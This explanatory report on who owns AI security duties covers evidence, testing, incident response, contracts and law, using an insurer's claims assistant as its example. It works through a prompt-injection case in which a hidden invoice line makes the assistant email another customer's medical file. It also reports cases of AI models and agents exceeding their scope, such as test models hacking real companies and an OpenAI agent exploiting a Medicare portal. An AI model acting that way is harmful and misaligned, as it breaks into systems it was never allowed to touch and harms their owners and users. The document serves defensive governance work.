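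The model developer is the slowest of the three for the insurer, but its fix would help every other customer, so the software firm should report the finding anyway, which it can do without a contract. Anthropic, for example, publishes a disclosure policy with a form for security reports. SecurityWeek describes three flaws that the security company Tenable found in Google's Gemini products, and Google patched all three after Tenable notified it. Google owned the whole product in that case, but a model developer that receives a report about someone else's claims assistant may reasonably reply that the harness should have checked the account number.

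### CoSAI's evidence by layer

CoSAI sorts evidence into five categories: governance (policies and approvals), technical (configurations and designs), operational (logs and alerts), assessment (the results of tests and audits) and attestation (statements by an outside party). It then lists the main documents for each layer.

| Layer | Main documents | Who would supply them for the claims assistant |
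|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | AI policy, risk register, training records, audit reports | Insurer |
| Information | Privacy impact assessments, descriptions of datasets and their origins, consent records | Insurer and model developer |
| Application | Architecture documents, safety tests, tests of the human override, records of the agent's actions | Software firm |
| Platform | SOC 2 reports, guardrail settings, list of models | Cloud company |
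| Model | Model cards, training data documents, red team reports, signed build records | Model developer |

A model card is the developer's own description of a model, its intended uses and its test results. A SOC 2 report is an outside auditor's report on a service company's controls. CoSAI expects cloud companies to have the Type II version, which covers how the controls worked over a period, not just on one day. Neither document covers the claims assistant itself.

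The list has two gaps that matter to the insurer. Red team reports appear only in the model layer, although CoSAI expects adversarial testing of the application and platform too. Operational evidence isn't the primary kind for any layer, and the item closest to a log is the record of an agent's actions. Logs are the best evidence of what the assistant did with real claims, so the insurer should add records of prompts, refused database requests and sent emails.

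CoSAI also sets a minimum for each type of supplier. Model providers must provide model cards, training data documents, bias evaluations, red team results and a component inventory. Cloud companies must provide a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of a penetration test and commitments on how fast they respond to incidents. The other two types are companies that sell agent platforms and companies that sell finished software. The software firm has no entry of its own and fits best under finished software, where CoSAI asks for everything that applies to the supplier's product. For the claims assistant, that should include the full report of the application test.

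### When a supplier refuses access

A cloud company has good reasons to keep one customer's testers off servers that others share, and it may not want to hand out a list of its weaknesses. An assessor can still ask for these, starting with the most useful:

- written permission to test the insurer's or software firm's own account, with a list of forbidden methods
- a chance to read the full test report under a confidentiality agreement, without keeping a copy
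- a summary with the tester's name, the dates, the systems in scope, and the number of findings fixed and still open
- written answers to specific questions, signed by a named person

Kressel and colleagues include sets of interview questions and answers that an assessor can adapt for the written questions. The scope is the most important part of a summary to read closely, because a clean result for the company's billing website is no evidence that its model servers are secure.

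Suppliers can choose to give outsiders more access. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic describes an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. No insurer will get terms like these, but it can ask any supplier whether an outsider has had such access and what the outsider found.

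If the supplier refuses everything, the assessor writes "refused" and the date in the register's evidence column. The measure then gets no credit on any attack path, and the insurer has the same choices as when an owner refuses to act.

### The 2026 test incidents

Red teaming is itself risky, so it needs owners for its scope (which systems the testers may attack), its containment (what keeps the attack inside the test) and its notice (who informs anyone harmed by the test). Several incidents in 2026 showed how these duties can go unowned when two companies are involved. Anthropic, Meta and Google all hired Irregular, a security company that tests models before release. In some of its tests, an environment that should have been closed had internet access, and models reached the systems of real organisations.

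| Company | How the public found out | What the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own announcement on 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with its partner, and fixes approached "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| Meta | Confirmation on 5 August, with a press report | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Confirmation on 18 September, after a press report | No damage, so no need for a public announcement |

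**Scope.** Irregular designed the scenarios and says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a fictional company name in one of them matched a real website because of an oversight. According to Irregular, the model's instructions gave the target's addresses inside the test network, while Anthropic says that none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, since naming a target doesn't put everything else off limits. A written scope needs either a list of forbidden systems or a list of permitted systems with a rule that forbids all others.

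The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed the containment failure on its testing partner's configuration. That is plausible because the partner, Irregular, ran the environment, but Anthropic's account makes ownership less clear. Neither company knew about the open connection, and Anthropic says both sides had measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as checking every internet path before the tests and watching the logs during them.

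Irregular seems to agree that the setup was a joint responsibility, since it plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also says a typical round of testing takes 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for checks. The incidents are hard to spot in the logs because records of simulated attacks look suspicious by design and because, according to Irregular, they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

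The developer should still be accountable. It chooses the tester, supplies an unreleased model and, in Anthropic's case, runs the model without the usual safeguards. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) similarly calls misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The argument for Meta's position is that a company hires a specialist because it can't do the work itself. That is a fair reason to claim money back from the specialist, but the developer can still ask for proof that the test network is closed.

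Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which the institute's testers had done so. In a test like that, testers have to rely on the written scope and live monitoring instead of isolation.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Google's incidents happened in May, and *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google says it made sure the three companies knew. Its reason for not going further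 is defensible if the companies agreed that they had suffered no damage, but other customers of the same testing company also had an interest in knowing.

The number of incidents is also uncertain. Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular didn't give a total. Anthropic's first count was wrong because its search of about 141,000 test runs missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered those transcripts only while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

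Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards. Testing partners must now meet set requirements before they run such models without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic also rebuilt one incident as a simulated test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about what a simulation can predict, but even the lower rate is far too high to rely on the model's judgement instead of a closed network. Legal liability for the incidents was still unsettled when The Record covered them in August.

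### Owners for a test of the claims assistant

If the testing company plants invoices in the live system to test the claims assistant, the assistant might email a real policyholder's medical letter to a tester, or a handler might approve a payment that nobody can get back.

| Duty | Owner | Check before the test starts |
|---|---|---|
| List of systems the testers may attack, with everything else forbidden | Insurer (head of claims) | Testing company and software firm sign the list |
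| Copy of the assistant with invented customers | Software firm | Insurer searches the copy for ten real policyholders and finds none |
| Mail and payment systems that the copy can't reach | Insurer (IT department) | Testing company sends an email and a €1 payment from the copy, and both fail |
| Live reading of the logs, with power to stop the test | Testing company | A practice stop |
| Calls to anyone outside whom the test affects | Insurer (security team) | Name and phone number in the test plan |
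| Permission from the cloud company | Software firm | Written reply on file |

The insurer is accountable for all six because it commissioned the test. The check on the mail and payment systems matters most. A diagram or an assurance from the IT department would only reflect what people believe about the copy, as Anthropic's prompts did when they stated that its models had no internet access.

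## Incident response, contracts and legal duties

Suppose the invoice attack succeeds against the live claims assistant. On Tuesday, a handler opens a collision claim and asks the assistant to summarize the repair invoice. A hidden line in the invoice makes the assistant look up the other driver and email her file, including a medical letter, to the claimant. On Thursday, the other driver phones the insurer to ask how a stranger knows about her back injury.

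Incident response follows such a call and consists of detecting the attack, containing it, repairing the fault, restoring normal operation and notifying the people affected. The ownership register lists who maintains each measure, but responders also need to know who can currently read each log and turn off each component.

### Who holds each log

| Log | Holder | What it shows about this attack |
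|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Insurer (IT department) | The email, its recipient and the attached file |
| Customer database | Insurer (database team) | The assistant's account opened the other driver's record |
| Identity system | Insurer (IT department) | When the account received its token |
| Application and harness | Software firm | The invoice text, the model's two requests and the handler's name |
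| Requests to the model | Cloud company, and the software firm if it switched on its own copy | The time and the model version |

The insurer could have detected this attack itself on Tuesday. The database log and the mail log each contain an ordinary entry, but together they show that the assistant opened one person's record and emailed it to someone else. The security team could set an alert for any email to a claimant that contains another customer's policy number.

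Only the software firm's log shows the cause, so until the firm opens it, the insurer doesn't know whether the assistant acted on instructions in an invoice, instructions from a handler or a faulty update. According to CoSAI, the first assessment of an incident stalls at this point if nobody has assigned owners for detection, containment and repair.

### Five switches

| Switch | Who can use it | What it stops | Drawback |
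|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool's credential | Insurer (IT department) | All emails from the assistant | A token already issued may work until it expires |
| Assistant's database account | Insurer (database team) | All lookups | Handlers look up customers themselves |
| Filter on incoming documents | Software firm | Copies of this invoice | Reworded invoices still pass |
| Model version | Software firm | Possibly this wording | Needs testing first |
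| Whole service | Software firm, the insurer by blocking staff logins, or the cloud company by suspending the account | Everything | Claims pile up |

The IT department should revoke the email credential first, because that stops the leak and leaves handlers with a working assistant. Closing the database account comes next if anyone suspects that data could leak another way. Changing the filter or the model is part of the later repair, since neither change guarantees that the next invoice won't cause another leak.

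An on-call technician should be able to turn off the email tool without a meeting, but only the head of claims should be able to turn it back on, because a mistaken restart could leak another file. If the technician shuts it down by mistake, the insurer's staff only have to write emails by hand for an afternoon.

Evidence can disappear during containment. The account is in no-retention mode, so the cloud company has no copy of the prompt, and the software firm has to keep its own log from being overwritten. The insurer should keep the original PDF, because the extracted text doesn't show that the instruction was in white text on a white background. If the assistant keeps notes between claims, the firm should copy them before clearing them, in case the instruction added something to them.

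### Repair, recovery and notice

The repair starts with finding out how much the assistant leaked. Suppose it has sent 9,000 emails since the insurer installed it. A search for emails containing a policy number that isn't the recipient's finds 40, and handlers recognise 37 of them as legitimate emails about collisions. The other three are leaks, one of them from March. There may be more, because the search misses any email that described another person without giving a policy number.

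The database team then limits the account's permission to the customer whose claim is on the screen, and the testing company replays the saved invoice and tries new wordings. Recovery can happen in stages, starting with lookups, then emails that a handler reads before sending, and finally automatic emails if the insurer still wants them. The head of claims approves each stage.

The insurer must notify the three customers and probably the data protection authority. The software firm should warn any other customers to whom it sold similar assistants, because the next attacker may try the same invoice on them. It can also send the invoice to the model developer for use in training.

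### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing got into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. It ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

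Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. There, without an account or password, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records.

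The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. The table uses Australian time.

| Period | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June, until OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI or Services Australia, by noticing the traffic |
| OpenAI's record, until its email of 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
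| Email at 2.42 am, until staff read it on 11 September at 2.12 pm | 35.5 hours | Either side, by using a channel that someone watches |
| Reading of the email, until the portal went offline on 15 September at 6 pm | Just over 4 days | Services Australia |

The portal stayed open for about 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI knew about the weakness for 34 of them. OpenAI had emailed an inbox that the public uses to report security flaws and that the agency's staff checked once a day. The staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact "low" and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute both heard on 19 September, the institute after someone in a minister's office texted to ask whether the agency had involved it.

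### Who could detect the breach

OpenAI and Services Australia each held logs of the agent's activity, but neither noticed it at the time. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

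Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the hack. The government has not published the resulting report. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place". That claim is hard to reconcile with this case, and outsiders can't check it without the report.

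OpenAI's models also reached other Australian sites. At the Victorian Department of Health, they used an access key that someone had left exposed. At a New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the public mapping tool gave out credentials, and the system returned internal logs and settings. The models did not get past the access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

Kwon suggested at the hearing that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. They should, because only a website's operator can remove an exposed key. But OpenAI was responsible for limiting where its agents could go, and a website's weak security doesn't excuse a missing limit. An ownership register would list website security and agent limits separately.

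### Who owed notice

OpenAI could choose whether to report the breach it found. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion. Both said they would welcome a duty to report.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A developer that reports every suspicion could swamp recipients, and OpenAI had a lot to check. It has since informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents.

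The argument for waiting is still weak here. Any criminal who found the flaw could have exploited it, and Services Australia held server logs that could have helped settle the facts. The delay also did not produce an accurate notice. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

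OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for both the breach and the response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told members of parliament at the hearing, "Our response here was not good enough." He said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another case within 48 hours, which suggests the earlier delay was avoidable.

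On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to legislate in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could penalise developers that don't notify the government "rapidly", and a proposed offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

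OpenAI will probably face no penalty. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Companies that report promptly will probably get some protection from penalties under the new rules, according to the same article. That would be sensible, because a developer that fears prosecution has a reason not to search its old logs.

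### A vendor's survey on who owns an incident

Many organisations haven't decided who runs a response. In a Fastly survey cited in an Infosecurity Magazine opinion article, 73% of organisations hold the chief information security officer ultimately accountable for a breach. Ownership is clear at 43% of organisations and unclear at another 43%, by their own account. IT operations staff help manage incidents at 69% of the organisations, and cybersecurity teams do at 64%.

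Fastly's *AI-First Businesses are Paying an "AI Speed Tax"* (2026) reports that the research firm Sapio surveyed 2,000 IT decision-makers at large organisations online in late 2025. Fastly sells security products and paid for the survey. The answers are opinions about ownership, and nobody checked them against what happened in an incident.

Fastly also separates "AI-first" companies, which built AI into their main processes from the start. *The AI Speed Tax* (Lehtinen-Vela), Fastly's own summary, says 51% of them report confusion over who owns incident response, compared with 23% of the others. They also take longer to recover, averaging 6.8 months compared with 3.9. Fastly gives the gap as 80 days, though the two averages differ by nearly three months. The companies classified themselves, and the AI-first ones may differ in size, age or industry, so the survey can't show that AI caused either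 difference.

The basic finding is plausible, because a security chief can be accountable for a breach without controlling anything that would stop it. The insurer's chief can order the IT department to withdraw the email credential but can't change the software firm's filter. The insurer can get a say over the filter only through a contract.

### What a contract should fix in advance

The insurer's contract with the software firm should cover at least four things.

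| Term | Weak version | Version the insurer can use in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Promptly" | Within 24 hours of a suspected leak, by phone to a named duty officer, with corrections as facts change |
| Logs | "Reasonable cooperation" | Prompt and tool logs for a named claim within four hours, kept for at least a year |
| Security | "Industry standard measures" | The software firm's entries in the ownership register, with a deadline for each type of fix |
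| Liability | One low limit for everything | A higher limit for leaks of personal data, backed by the firm's own insurance |

Notice periods add up along the chain of companies. Suppose the software firm discovers the leak on Friday at 5 pm and, as its contract allows, tells the insurer three working days later, on Wednesday at 5 pm. If the insurer then takes the full 72 hours that EU data protection law generally allows for telling the authority, the authority hears on Saturday, eight days after the discovery. With a 24-hour clause, the same chain takes four days. The software firm needs a similar clause in its contract with the cloud company, because it can't report a leak it doesn't know about.

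CoSAI makes cloud companies responsible for giving notice of platform incidents, but a customer still has to get a deadline into the contract. A publicly announced schedule is weaker because the company can change it at any time. A ministerial staff member's email in the Medicare documents cites news reports that OpenAI would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Neither period would meet a 72-hour deadline.

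Business software contracts commonly limit a supplier's liability to the fees of the previous 12 months. If the software firm charges €120,000 a year and a leak costs €400,000 in investigators, letters, lawyers and compensation, the insurer bears at least €280,000, or €160,000 if the limit is twice the annual fees. A higher limit usually raises the price, and it doesn't help if the firm can't pay, so the insurer should ask to see the firm's insurance certificate.

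A limit also binds only the companies that agreed to it. The driver whose medical letter leaked signed nothing with the software firm and can claim against the insurer for her full loss.

EU insurers have some legal help in these negotiations. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include assistance during incidents. Contracts for services that support critical functions must also include notice periods and rights of inspection and audit. A small insurer can point to the act when a large cloud company declines to change its standard terms.

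### Duties under EU and Californian law

Legal duties depend on each party's role, and one incident can trigger several deadlines. In the table, the software firm is again the provider of the AI system, and the insurer is its deployer.

| Party | Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Act, Article 53 | Give companies that build on the model the technical information they need | August 2025 |
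| Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Act, Article 55 | Protect the model and its servers, and report serious incidents without undue delay | August 2025 |
| Software firm, if the system is high-risk | AI Act, Article 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and resistant to manipulation | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Software firm, if the system is high-risk | AI Act, Article 25 | Agree in writing with suppliers on information and technical access | December 2027 or August 2028 |
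| Insurer, if the system is high-risk | AI Act, Article 26 | Supervise the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider at once | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Software firm, if its software is a covered product | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Warn authorities within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and give details within 72 | 11 September 2026 |
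| Insurer | General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | Report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | May 2018 |
| Developer of a frontier model | California's SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days | January 2026 |

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in an amending law that took effect in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the insurer has to rely on its contracts to get its logs, because it can't use Article 25 or Article 26.

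The claims assistant may never count as high-risk. The act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but a tool that summarises car repair invoices does neither. If an insurer used the same assistant to set health premiums, that use would be on the list, so the assessor should write down exactly what the tool does and ask a lawyer to check it against the list.

Where the act does apply, Article 25 also requires the original provider to cooperate with an insurer that becomes the provider by rebranding or substantially modifying the system. The written agreement with suppliers isn't compulsory for makers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so the volunteers behind the PDF package don't owe the software firm one.

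Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner for deaths or widespread harm. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the leaked medical letter might qualify if the assistant were high-risk. The insurer would then have to tell the software firm, which would have to tell the authority.

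The Cyber Resilience Act sets a much shorter deadline, but it covers products with digital elements, and an application that staff reach only through a browser may fall outside it. If the act applies and criminals are exploiting a flaw in the PDF package, the software firm must give the early warning even though someone else wrote the code.

The data protection rules matter most for the insurer. They apply today, whatever the assistant's risk class, and cover the harm in the example. The software firm, which processes the data on the insurer's behalf, must tell the insurer about the leak without undue delay. Because a medical letter is sensitive, the insurer will probably also have to tell the driver. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline for notifying the regulator from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, but this leak would probably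 still qualify.

California's SB 53 covers far larger harms. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. The leaked medical letter would not qualify. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't either, since it injured nobody, so the law would have done little for Services Australia even if the portal had been in California.

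### The Air Canada ruling

A company can be liable for what its AI system tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which CoSAI recounts, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a customer who had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

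Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

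A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence about how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning is ordinary, because companies are already responsible for what their websites tell customers. If the claims assistant emails a customer that her policy covers a hire car when it doesn't, and she spends €600 on one, a court could well make the insurer pay. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the software firm, subject to the limit in their contract. The tribunal didn't address that kind of claim, because no chatbot supplier was a party to the case.

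A customer who tricks the system is in a weaker position than one who believes its answer, as the customer who asked Air Canada about fares did. CoSAI also describes someone who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1, and doesn't report that anyone got the car. A buyer who has worked to extract an absurd promise can hardly claim to have relied on it. The same goes for the claimant who hid a line in his invoice, if the assistant promises him a larger payment. The driver whose file he received didn't rely on anything the assistant wrote, so her claim against the insurer would rest on data protection law.
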